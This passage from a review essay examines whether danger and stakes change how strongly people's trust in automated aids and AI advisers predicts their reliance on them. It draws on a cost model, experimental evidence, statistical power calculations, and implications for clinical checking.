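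| Fog | 1,000 | 80 | 150 | Aid |

Making the loss from an error ten times larger changes neither choice, but the fog reverses both. This supports a narrow version of the view that danger makes people rely on machines. They should do so when the danger impairs them more than it impairs the aid. If the same fog also blinded the car's cameras and lowered the aid's accuracy to 80%, the driver would do better alone, with an expected loss of 15 instead of 20 when the loss from an error is 100. Fog is a situational risk in both cases, so knowing that the danger comes from the situation is not enough to predict whether people will rely on the aid.

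This second case also fits the main objection to Lyons and Stokes's convoy experiment, which is that the record of attacks made the human adviser's route look worse. More serious consequences for choosing the wrong route would not, by themselves, give anyone a reason to switch to the map.

Some older models of trust have a similar structure. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automation over manual control equals their trust minus their self-confidence:

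preference = trust − self-confidence

The equation contains no separate term for stakes. Trust and self-confidence each carry over from one decision to the next and move only part of the way towards the person's latest belief about what the machine, or they themselves, can do. With *s* as the share of the distance covered at each step, and leaving out random variation, self-confidence changes like this:

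new self-confidence = (1 − s)·old self-confidence + s·current belief in own ability

This can delay the response to danger. Suppose *s* is 0.3, trust stays at 0.92, and fog lowers the driver's belief in their own ability from 0.98 to 0.85. After one step, self-confidence is 0.941, so the driver still prefers to drive. After two steps it is about 0.914, and the driver prefers the automation. Researchers who recorded only the first decision in the fog would miss this switch, which would show up in later decisions.

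Differences in self-confidence can also hide the effect of trust. Two drivers may both rate their trust in the automation at five out of seven, but in fog the one who doubts her own vision leaves it on and the one who is confident in his switches it off. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that trust and reliance are more closely related as situations become more novel and combat systems more complex. One reason may be that people in unfamiliar situations have less confidence in their own judgement, so their opinion of the machine has more influence on whether they rely on it.

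### Blame, fear and results that do not fit

The cost model assumes that an error is equally bad whoever makes it, but people may feel worse about an accident if they caused it by handing control to a machine. If so, *L* no longer cancels. In fog, the driver alone is wrong 15% of the time and the aid 8%, so the driver should keep control if an error by the aid feels more than 1.875 times as bad as their own. Blame could also make people rely on the aid more, for example if an employer would forgive a mistake by an approved system but not one by an employee who overruled it.

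The model also assumes that people care only about the average loss. A risk-averse person might treat a loss of 100 as if it were 300, which would raise the threshold for following the aid without checking from 0.98 to about 0.993. Risk aversion therefore makes people check more. It makes no difference when they cannot check, because if both options could lead to the same loss, even a very cautious person should choose the option less likely to cause it.

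The amount at stake can still matter when acting takes effort. In the air-defence game that Shaw describes, people intervened more often when they had more money to lose, even though the amount did not affect when intervening was likely to gain points. But intervening takes effort, and the larger amount may have made that effort seem worthwhile. If so, deciding whether to intervene was like deciding whether to check.

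Fear could affect almost every part of the model. A frightened person may overestimate how likely the aid is to fail, lose confidence in their own judgement, or not compare the options at all. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) tests whether feelings such as anxiety and confidence mediate the effect of perceived risk on drivers' trust in an automated vehicle. If they do, two people facing the same danger with the same information could make opposite choices.

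Chancey's finding that trust mattered only for the group threatened with a longer session fits the model if the threat raised the stakes from very low to moderate. The Michigan results fit less easily. The model could explain the weaker link in the fog in two different ways, and it does not explain why unreliable warnings weakened the link with performance on the other task. The early Georgia Tech experiment on costly mistakes supports the model on the cost of errors but contradicts it on the cost of checking. People relied on the aid more when *c* fell, whereas the model predicts that they would rely on it less, because a lower *c* raises the threshold for following the aid without checking.

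## Whether the experiments create real risk and can detect moderation

Raising the stakes in the cost model only requires increasing *L*, but an experimenter has to convince participants that more is at stake without endangering them or changing anything else that affects trust. Experiments have varied widely in how well they do this. Even among those with a convincing danger, most had too few participants to show whether the danger changed the link between trust and reliance.

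### Five ways to create risk

| Source of risk | What the participant stands to lose | Was perceived risk checked? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story (convoy task) | Nothing real | Pearson and colleagues asked one question about it | In the original version, how far the human's advice clashed with the record of attacks |
| Threat of a longer session (Chancey and Handley; the joystick experiment) | Unpaid time | Yes, by questionnaire | Perhaps how hard people tried at every task |
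| Money (Wiczorek and Manzey) | Up to €8 | No | Nothing, as everyone faced the same stakes |
| Bad weather in a simulator (Ebinger and colleagues) | Half the payment, or so drivers believed | No rating reported | How the car drove, and how much practice drivers had |
| Virtual height (the Berlin experiment) | Nothing real, but a mistake could lead to a frightening simulated fall | Yes, by single ratings and a questionnaire | Perhaps nervousness and walking speed |

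Cover stories are easy to write and can describe any danger, but choosing the wrong route for an imaginary convoy causes no real harm. Pearson and colleagues also criticise the original convoy experiment for not measuring trust. Without that measurement, the experiment could not have tested the link between trust and reliance, however frightening the story was.

The threat of a longer session is a real inconvenience if people believe it. Participants in the joystick experiment seem to have believed it, at least after the practice round, when the threatened group rated the risk much higher than the other group did. But the other group's average rating was 30, close to the middle of the scale (32.5), so the "low-risk" group did not feel especially safe. The experiment therefore compared moderate with high perceived risk and cannot show how trust relates to reliance when nothing is at stake.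 The experimenters never carried out the threat, and participants who guessed during the session that they wouldn't would have perceived about the same risk as the other group.

Financial risk is more believable, but the amounts are small. Participants in the simulated chemical plant earned an average of €13.10 out of a possible €15. They judged about 195 containers over the two working sessions, so even if the whole €8 bonus had depended on the containers, each decision would have been worth about four cents. The cost model suggests that even an €800 bonus might have made little difference, because participants could not check the alarms.

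Ebinger and colleagues chose heavy rain because an earlier simulator study had found that it made a drive feel riskier. That finding applies only to rain, but the drivers in Ebinger's study also faced a drifting car and a threat to their pay.

The evidence that participants perceived danger is strongest for the virtual mast. Height explained about half of the variation in the ramp ratings that remained after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Height also made a mistake more severe without making harm more likely. Experiments that make harm more likely often make the aid look worse too, because the aid's failures are one source of harm.

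### The ethical limit

Participants' ratings of danger at 70 metres were clearly higher than near the ground but not extreme. The Berlin psychologists did not want to frighten them more, because they thought a stronger sense of danger might come close to being unethical. They warned people about the heights in the invitation, which probably kept some who dislike heights from signing up. They also screened participants for a severe fear of heights and told them they could take the headset off at any time. They excluded one person after the screening, and another stopped after first seeing the 70-metre drop.

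These precautions were right, but they removed the people for whom the danger would have felt most real. Any ethical experiment has this problem to some extent, because participants must know that they can leave and that nobody will let them come to harm. Laboratory results therefore come from lower levels of danger. If trust matters most at moderate stakes, as the cost model suggests, experiments might show its influence growing with danger but never reach the level at which it shrinks again.

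Researchers can observe pilots or surgeons whose mistakes have terrible consequences. But they cannot assign danger at random, and a dangerous flight usually also differs from a safe one in workload and in how well the automation performs.

### Confounds

The study by Ebinger and colleagues has two confounds, which are things that changed along with the risk and could explain the result instead. Everyone drove in sunshine first and in rain second, because collaborators had other research questions. The researchers also told drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation. A driver who was told this and then felt the car drift may have concluded that the new version was worse. Trust in the old version also may not have carried over to the new one, which weakens the researchers' argument that practice should have worked against their result.

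The rainy drive also combined rain, a drifting car and a threat to drivers' pay, which could affect the link between trust and reliance in opposite ways. The drifting might make everyone take the wheel, which would narrow the gap in reliance between trusting and distrustful drivers, while the threat to pay might widen it. Separating the three effects would take eight versions of the drive, one for each combination.

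An aid that never errs can leave too little variation in trust to explain much of the variation in reliance. The aids in the Berlin experiment were right every time, which kept their behaviour the same at both heights, but trust rose during the session until both groups rated their aid highly. Suppose trust and reliance correlate at .50. If the spread of trust halves while each point of trust still changes reliance by the same amount, the correlation falls to about .28. A manipulation that only makes people's trust more alike can therefore look like moderation. Comparing slopes with the coefficient b3 avoids this mistake, though a narrow spread of trust still makes the slopes harder to estimate.

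### A significant result beside a non-significant one

Chancey and Handley detected indirect effects of trust in their high-risk group but not in their low-risk group. These results do not show that the effects differed between the groups, because each test compared one group's effect with zero, and a test of moderation has to compare the groups' effects with each other.

The usual way to compare correlations from two separate groups is to transform each with the inverse hyperbolic tangent and divide the difference by its standard error:

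z = (atanh r₁ − atanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

With 44 people in each group, as in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, the bottom of the fraction is 0.221. For correlations of .50 and .10, *z* is (0.549 − 0.100)/0.221, or 2.03, which corresponds to a *p* value of about .04. The table gives this and two other invented cases:

| Correlation at high risk | Correlation at low risk | *p* for the difference |
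|---|---|---|
| .50 (p < .001) | .10 (p = .52) | .04 |
| .40 (p = .007) | .10 (p = .52) | .14 |
| .30 (p = .048) | .29 (p = .056) | .96 |

In all three rows, trust significantly predicts reliance at high risk but not at low risk. Only the top row is reasonable evidence that risk changed the link between trust and reliance. In the bottom row, the high-risk and low-risk groups are practically identical.

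Chancey and Handley reported indirect effects, which multiply *a* (the effect of the alarm's errors on trust) by *b* (the effect of trust on behaviour). An indirect effect can be larger at high risk because either path is stronger, but trust guides behaviour more closely only if *b* is stronger. Suppose the indirect effect rises from 0.05 at low risk to 0.20 at high risk. This could happen because *a* stays at 0.5 while *b* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, or because *b* stays at 0.25 while *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In the second case, the threat may simply have made people watch the alarm more carefully and adjust their trust to what they saw. Researchers must therefore decide which paths in their model can vary with risk. Fossum (2023), in *Impacts of Model Specification on Statistical Power and Type I Error Rate*, examines how this choice affects the chances of detecting a real effect and of reporting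 a false one.

### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose researchers divide *N* people equally between low and high risk, and reliance has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The main effect of risk is the difference between the two groups' average reliance, and its standard error is 2/√*N*. To test the interaction, the researchers split each group in half by trust and ask whether the gap in reliance between more and less trusting people is larger at high risk. This comparison uses four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is 4/√*N*.

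Doubling the standard error means that the researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, they need sixteen times as many. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the numbers are roughly:

| Effect | Size in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of risk | 0.5 | 125 |
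| Interaction of trust and risk | 0.5 | 500 |
| Interaction of trust and risk | 0.25 | 2,000 |

Using each person's full trust score instead of two categories makes the interaction somewhat easier to detect. Testing the same people at both levels of risk helps more, because each person's reliance at one level is compared with their own reliance at the other. If reliance at the two levels correlates at .50, detecting the interaction in the middle row takes about 125 people instead of 500.

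None of the experiments that varied risk within the same people came close to that number. The Berlin psychologists calculated in advance that 62 people would be enough to detect medium-sized effects, but that calculation was for comparing averages, not for testing whether height changed the effect of trust. Ebinger and colleagues had takeover data from only 34 of their 40 drivers and gaze data from 33.

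Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found significant moderation with 37 drivers. Each driver completed four drives, which gives more information than one drive would, but the sample still captures only 37 people's general tendencies to trust. Significant effects in small studies also tend to be overestimates, because only large estimates reach significance. Both are reasons to replicate the study before concluding that risk weakens the link between trust and reliance.

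Studies that compare separate groups are less likely to detect moderation. If the true correlations were .40 and .10, a study with 44 people in each group would have about a 31% chance of finding a significant difference, and would need about 154 per group for an 80% chance. Unreliable questionnaires increase the number of people needed. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often measured trust with scales they had made themselves, often a single question. If 30% of the variation in people's answers is noise (a reliability of .70), the same true correlations would appear as about .33 and .08, and the study would need about 228 people per group for an 80% chance.

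### Floors and ceilings

When people rely on an aid almost always or almost never, an interaction between risk and trust can appear or vanish for reasons unrelated to how people weigh their trust. In the chemical plant experiment, participants responded to over 90% of alarms when most alarms were genuine, so trusting people could hardly respond more often than the rest. In the Berlin experiment, people with a partial diagnosis had to look at the readings to do the task, however much they trusted the aid.

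The hypothetical figures below are the percentage of times people follow an aid. The last column compares odds (the chance of following divided by the chance of not following).

| Case | Low trust → high trust, at low risk | Low trust → high trust, at high risk | How many times greater high trust makes the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at low risk | 95% → 98.3% | 50% → 75% | 3 at low risk, 3 at high risk |
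| Floor at high risk | 50% → 67% | 2% → 7.5% | 2 at low risk, 4 at high risk |

In the upper row, a researcher who analyses percentages finds that trust matters far more at high risk, because the gap grows from about 3 points to 25, while one who analyses odds finds no moderation. In the lower row, the gap in percentages shrinks but the odds ratio doubles, so the two researchers would report opposite effects of risk.

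The softened version of Mayer and colleagues' rule follows the pattern in the upper row. Its formula has no product term, so trust multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level of risk, but the gap in percentages widens and then closes as risk rises.

The better measure depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers will go unchecked should look at percentages, while a psychologist who wants to know whether danger changes how trust affects reliance may prefer odds. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data, and pilot the task to make sure that most people check some of the time.

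### Whether perceived risk is a moderator at all

Perceived risk changes with experience, not only when an experimenter adjusts the situation. On the virtual mast, people rated the ramp as less risky by the end of the session, although its height was the same. Kohn and colleagues, however, describe perceived risk as a situational moderator that does not depend on how trustworthy the machine seems and does not change with feedback, so they leave its measurement out of their review.

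Perceived risk may also depend on trust. In the cost model, someone who thinks an error would cost 100 expects to lose 10 by following the aid unchecked if they believe it is right 90% of the time, but only 1 if they believe it is right 99% of the time. If "perceived risk" means the danger of depending on this aid, more trust lowers it almost by definition. The cost of an error, *L*, doesn't depend on trust in this way.

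Detweiler and Broekens, in *Trust in Online Technology*, propose a similar model, in which perceived risk arises when a person has a goal, lacks full control over the technology and is unsure of its ability. They tested it with a website that posed as a new automated investing tool. Perceived risk correlated strongly with trust (−.68) and less strongly with the software's perceived ability (−.42). But only 26 people completed the survey, so the correlation with trust could plausibly lie between about −.40 and −.85. They also varied the source of the software's performance record and whether users could undo an investment, but neither had a detectable effect. More than half of the participants spent under a minute on the main page, so many may have missed these details.

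A much larger experiment gives a weaker correlation. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name David or a numbered bot name, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations, chosen at random. Participants then rated how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and, in a single question, how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

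The trust questionnaire measured cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, separately from affective trust, which concerns warmth and goodwill. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying these gives the indirect effect of human-likeness on perceived risk through cognitive trust, about −0.07. This effect was somewhat stronger among people who said they knew little about finance (−0.093) than among those who said they knew a lot (−0.060).

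The human-like design did not, however, make the advice seem less risky overall. Human-likeness also had a direct association of +0.154 with perceived risk, so people who found the adviser more human-like perceived slightly more risk in total (0.154 − 0.070 = +0.084). According to the abstract, both kinds of trust lead to lower perceived risk, but in the results affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk or had no clear effect.

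The random assignment does not settle whether human-likeness raised trust either. The designs changed how human-like the adviser seemed, but neither kind of trust differed significantly between designs. The sample may again have been too small. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points. If the estimated link between human-likeness and cognitive trust is causal, that should raise cognitive trust by about 0.06 points. Even with 1,256 people, the chance of detecting a change that small is only about one in four. The resulting fall in perceived risk would be about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

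Reani and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish a causal order. Participants gave all the ratings in one session, so some may have judged the adviser incompetent because they disliked the investment. The experiment also did not measure reliance, because nobody invested real money.

Cognitive trust and perceived risk correlated at only −.12, against −.68 in the smaller study. The questions about risk may explain much of the difference. The single question probably combined the risk of the investment with the risk of relying on this adviser. Trust should lower only the second, because markets can fall however good the adviser is.

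If trust does lower perceived risk, the usual analysis, which holds perceived risk constant, can understate the total effect of trust. Suppose an extra point of trust raises reliance by 4 percentage points directly and also lowers perceived risk by half a point, and each point of perceived risk reduces reliance by 10 percentage points. The total effect of trust is then 9 percentage points, but the estimate with perceived risk held constant would be only 4. Comparing people who perceive a lot of risk with people who perceive little is also a problem, because it partly sorts them by trust and so leaves less variation in trust within each group.

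### A study that could separate the roles

The same study could find that the severity of an error's consequences moderates the link between trust and reliance, and that the perceived danger of depending on the aid mediates it. To test for both, researchers would have to vary that severity without changing the aid. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues probably came closest, using fog to vary visibility separately from the reliability of the warnings. But fog changes both what drivers can see and how dangerous the road feels.

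Money would be a cleaner way to create risk. Each participant could receive a sum at the start, as in the air-defence game, and lose a small, medium or large part of it for each error. Three levels are better than two because trust may have the most influence at the middle level. The aid would make the same few errors at every level, and participants would go through the levels in random order. They could always check the aid's answer at a small cost, which the researchers would set in a pilot study to keep people from checking almost always or almost never.

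Participants would rate their trust after some practice but before they learned what was at stake. Half of them could practise on a stretch of cases in which the aid did well and half on a stretch in which it did badly, so that trust varied for a known reason. The computer would record every check. Participants would rate risk only afterwards, giving one rating for the task and another for depending on the aid. *No Risk No Trust* also distinguishes these two kinds of risk.

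The researchers would preregister the interaction between trust and stakes, along with the scale for testing it. The Berlin psychologists preregistered their study, but they predicted an interaction between height and the type of aid.

If risk strengthens the effect of trust, the gap in checking between trusting and distrustful participants should widen as the stakes rise from small to medium. If risk makes everyone more careful, both groups should check more, by similar amounts. If it makes people rely more on the machine, both should check less. If the better practice record lowered perceived relational risk, and people who perceived less of it then checked less, that would suggest it is a mediator, but researchers would have to vary it directly to be sure that it caused the change.

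Such a study would need at least 125 people to detect a medium-sized interaction and about 500 to detect one half that size. Reani and colleagues recruited more than that online. Because participants worked on their own computers, they could risk losing money but could not experience a simulated height, such as standing on a virtual mast.

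## Whether the findings hold for advice from current AI systems

Almost all experiments so far have used alarms, route maps or driving automation. Each of these aids does one narrow job, and people usually find out soon whether it did it well. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may get several paragraphs with one mistake and not discover it for years. Few researchers have tested whether risk changes the link between trust and reliance for this kind of advice.

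### How AI advice differs from an alarm

Reliance on a chatbot is harder to measure than reliance on an alarm, because an operator either responds to an alarm or doesn't, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice can copy the answer, rewrite half of it or keep a single idea. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) had participants write plans, let them ask an AI system for help, and scored how similar each final plan was to the AI's text. When participants had asked for advice, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they had declined it. They stayed closer to the advice if they were more confident in the AI and less confident in their own planning, much as Gao and Lee's model of trust minus self-confidence would predict. But the similarity score doesn't measure how carefully participants checked the advice before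 using it.

Errors are also harder to spot. An operator can often catch a false alarm by checking a gauge, but a language model may give reasons and references for a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared doctors' answers to the same cases with and without a language model's help. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model's answer lacked a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. When the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. The doctors judged whether a citation supported the answer, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to say that its citation supported it.

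People who use an alarm for a while can learn how often it is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to a chatbot's reliability only when they learned whether their answers were right. Ordinary users often don't get this feedback, so their trust may have little to do with how often the system is right.

Checking can take as much work as the task itself. To make sure a summary left nothing out, the lawyer has to read the contract, which is the work she wanted to avoid. If the cost model is right, the stakes at which trust best predicts reliance should therefore be higher for a contract summary than for a warning light. An omission also resembles an alarm staying silent, the case in which trust mattered least in the alarm studies.

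### Financial advice at high and low stakes

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) come closest to testing whether stakes change the link between trust and reliance for AI advice. They wrote eight short stories about people making financial decisions, such as whether to share a flat or what to do about a large holding in one company's stock. Each story had a different combination of high or low stakes, uncertainty (how far the outcome depended on unpredictable events) and verifiability (whether an accepted financial principle could show if the advice was good).

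ChatGPT wrote advice for each story. The researchers checked it, then rewrote it by hand in the style of a financial planner and in the style of an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Each of 285 US adults read four stories, each with one piece of advice, and rated the advice on ten statements from 1 to 7, for a total of 1,140 sets of ratings. Depending on the group, the advice had a label naming the matching source, a label naming a wrong source, or no label.

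Trust was the strongest correlate of intended reliance (β = .594), after controlling for how good participants thought the advice was overall and several other judgements. Overall quality was the next strongest (.206). The link between trust and intended reliance was nearly as strong in comparisons among each person's own ratings (.533), so it did not arise just because some people rate everything generously.

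High stakes made people more worried that the advice could cause financial harm or mislead someone (by 0.44 standard deviations). High stakes also lowered trust by 0.11 standard deviations and intended reliance by 0.16. The drop in intended reliance mostly disappeared once the analysis controlled for trust and the other judgements. These results mildly support the view that people rely less on advice when more is at stake, with their opinion of the advice accounting for most of the change.

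Kapadia and colleagues then tested whether stakes changed how trust and the other judgements related to intended reliance, and found no detectable effect (χ² = 5.22, 6 df, p = .737). They corrected this *p* value because they ran the same test for uncertainty and verifiability. Without the correction it would be about .52. The test of whether stakes changed how the other judgements related to trust was significant before correction (*p* ≈ .04) but not after it (*p* = .104). Stakes may therefore affect how people come to trust advice, even if they don't affect what people intend to do once they trust it.

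The test of intended reliance had six degrees of freedom because it combined six interactions, only one of which was between stakes and trust. A combined test can miss one stronger interaction when the other five are weak. If the interaction between stakes and trust had accounted for the whole test statistic of 5.22, testing it alone would have given a *p* value of about .02. Kapadia and colleagues do not report such a test.

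However, trust was slightly more closely related to intended reliance among people who knew more about finance (by .039 for each standard deviation of literacy, corrected p = .002). The study therefore seems to have had enough data to detect a fairly modest effect of stakes, at least on answers to these questions.

The larger problem is that participants had nothing to lose, since they received $3 whatever they answered and the money in the stories belonged to someone else. If trust guides behaviour only when a mistake could hurt the person relying on the aid, we would expect no difference between the high-stakes and low-stakes stories, because neither put participants at risk. The null result is therefore weak evidence against that view.

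The questions for trust and reliance were also nearly the same. One asked participants whether they would "trust this advice" in the character's situation, and the other whether they would "feel comfortable following" it. Someone who gives the first a six will probably do the same for the second, however much money is involved, and this alone could keep the link strong at both levels of stakes. A person can feel comfortable following advice and still look up the interest rate before acting on it. Participants had no chance to do that, and this study, like the large study of human-like AI advisers, did not record any real investment.

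Finally, fewer than a quarter of the ratings were for advice labelled as coming from an AI system. The result concerns written financial advice in general, and the link between trust and reliance could differ when people know that a machine wrote the advice.

### What people say they would let AI do

Other studies of stated preferences mostly find that people want AI to do less when more could go wrong. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 Swiss adults how far a human or an AI should be involved in 17 tasks, on a scale from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). The average was 67 for searching for information, 33 for a medical diagnosis, 26 for selecting a job candidate and 22 for a court judgment. Participants preferred less AI involvement in tasks they saw as riskier. But the simple correlation between perceived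 risk and preferred AI involvement across the tasks, calculated from the published averages, is only about −.30, partly because people also wanted humans to write novels and songs, which they considered low-risk.

Giving an AI system more control has a similar effect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers for a series of hypothetical tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

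Both studies concern the level of reliance, and neither shows whether trust matters more when the risk is higher. Interviews in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) address that question more directly. Some people who described themselves as broadly trusting used AI output directly for minor tasks but checked or restricted it for consequential ones. The researchers concluded that the stakes change how much trust people need before they act on it, which is close to the rule from Mayer and colleagues.

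### How the severity of a mistake affects trust

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how severe an AI system's mistake was and when it happened. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each saw a supposed AI system classify 14 images. The system made either no mistakes or one, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Every mistake was a false alarm about something harmless, and 117 other people had rated in advance how severe each one would be.

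Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups (p = .039). A severe mistake reduced trust most when it came on the last image, where ratings averaged 2.72, compared with 3.35 for a minor mistake at the same point. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues conclude that high stakes intensify the damage from a severe mistake, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the military role, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than in the matching group that saw no mistake (p = .0003). In the social media role, the difference was 0.55 points and not significant (p = .34). These results don't show that the two drops differed, and role did not interact significantly with either severity or timing in the overall analysis. With 16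 groups of about 23 people, the study could easily have missed such an interaction.

The experiment shows that people judge a machine partly by how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. In the cost model, a severe mistake may therefore lower a person's trust as well as raise *L*, even though it is no better evidence of how often the machine is wrong than a minor mistake. Participants never had to use the classifications, so the experiment doesn't test the level of reliance or its link with trust.

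### When a wrong answer costs money

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, recorded whether people used the advice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always say that they didn't know. Some could consult an AI system, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen the questions and a relatively weak model to produce wrong answers.

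In three of the five experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to earn $0.10 for each right answer and lose $0.10 for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know". The figures below are for people who had access to AI advice, without and then with money at stake:

| Experiment | Times they asked the AI, out of six | Right answers | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
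| Study 2 (812 people in all) | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | Advice appeared automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

People asked for advice less often when a mistake would cost them money, especially in Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments. They also gave more correct answers, presumably because they overruled the AI more often. The advice was equally bad with and without money at stake, so the money probably caused the change. This is good evidence that higher stakes reduce reliance on AI advice, though the reduction was small. With money at stake in Study 2, people with access to the AI would have lost an average of about 6 cents per question, and people without it about 1 cent.

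Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, so they could test only the level of reliance. Their samples were large enough to test the link between trust and reliance. With about 210 people in each of the two groups that had AI advice, a study would have about a 90% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of .40 and .10.

The results of a smaller experiment suggest the opposite. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They did this first alone and then with advice from an image classifier that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy, and told the high-stakes group that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

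The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions but gave more wrong answers when the classifier was wrong. The difference was significant but fairly small (r = .27). It can't have come from greater trust in the classifier, since the median rating was 3.38 in both groups. Always following the classifier was also a worse strategy at high stakes, because the accuracy targets were stricter. Someone with 70% accuracy would have lost the whole £4.50, but would have kept about £1 of the £1.50 in the low-stakes group.

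Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. This fits the narrow version of the view that people rely on machines when in danger, which is that they do so because they doubt themselves. Alternatively, people who think a disease is life-threatening may diagnose it whenever they are in doubt. If most of the AI's mistakes were false alarms, this caution would look like deference.

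In Johnson's study, when stakes were low, one standard deviation more deliberation time roughly tripled the odds that people would keep a right answer against wrong advice. At high stakes, extra time made almost no difference, because the interaction between time and stakes cancelled the benefit (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson reports that people at high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates support only the weaker claim that extra time did not help them.

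This experiment also tests the level of reliance. Johnson measured trust and could compare how strongly it correlates with reliance in each group, but with groups of only 24 and 28 people, there would be only about a 19% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of .40 and .10.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their opposite results. Marcoccia and colleagues let people avoid the AI or decline to answer, and its advice was almost useless. Johnson's participants had to make a diagnosis, saw the advice every time and would often have benefited from following it. Neither experiment involved professionals. It is hard to find experiments that vary the stakes for doctors, lawyers or recruiters and record whether they use AI advice.

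### Trust and the recorded use of advice

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured both trust in AI and use of an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Their three experiments involved more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports that access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Payment and feedback for each question improved performance but did not stop people from following bad advice. People who trusted AI more followed it more, but this finding covers the experiments as a whole, so it doesn't show whether payment changed the link between trust and reliance.

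In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. They then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts. Most of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow it. But they rated their trust after making the final decision, so some may have raised their rating to justify that decision. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more likely to follow the chatbot, even though they had less trust in its competence.

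The link was weaker among doctors. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then reconsider after seeing an AI system's advice. Trust predicted how much they used the advice, but explained only 5.8% of the variation (a correlation of about .24). One reason may be that the dermatologists seldom changed their minds, which left little variation in behaviour for trust to explain. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. Neither this study nor the flood-barrier experiment varied the stakes, so each measured the link at only one level of risk. No patient's treatment depended on the dermatologists' answers, and the link could be stronger or weaker in a clinic.

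## What this means for calibrating reliance in high-stakes decisions

A clinic that uses an AI aid has to decide which of the aid's answers doctors should check, even while psychologists disagree about how risk affects trust. Appropriate reliance depends on how often the aid is right, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and effort a check would take. The usual advice is to calibrate doctors' trust, which accounts only for how often the aid is right. A doctor who judges the aid's accuracy perfectly can therefore still be right to check an answer if an error would do enough harm.

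### The same trust, different decisions

Suppose the aid reads scans and is right 97% of the time on routine and urgent cases alike, and the doctors know this. By the threshold in the cost model, they should follow it unchecked only when their *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. With invented costs, and checks that catch every error, the two kinds of case look like this:

| Case | Cost of an error (*L*) | Cost of a check (*c*) | Lowest *p* for following unchecked | Average loss if unchecked | Better choice |
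|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.2 | Follow |
| Urgent | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 30 | Check |

The doctors' trust is the same, and correct, in both rows. A check costs more than it saves on a routine case but a third of what it saves on an urgent one, even though I assumed that urgent checks cost five times as much because of the delay.

Delay can also make checking the wrong choice. If waiting for a second reading would harm the patient by more than 30, the doctor should act on the aid's answer at once. High stakes alone are therefore not enough reason to check.

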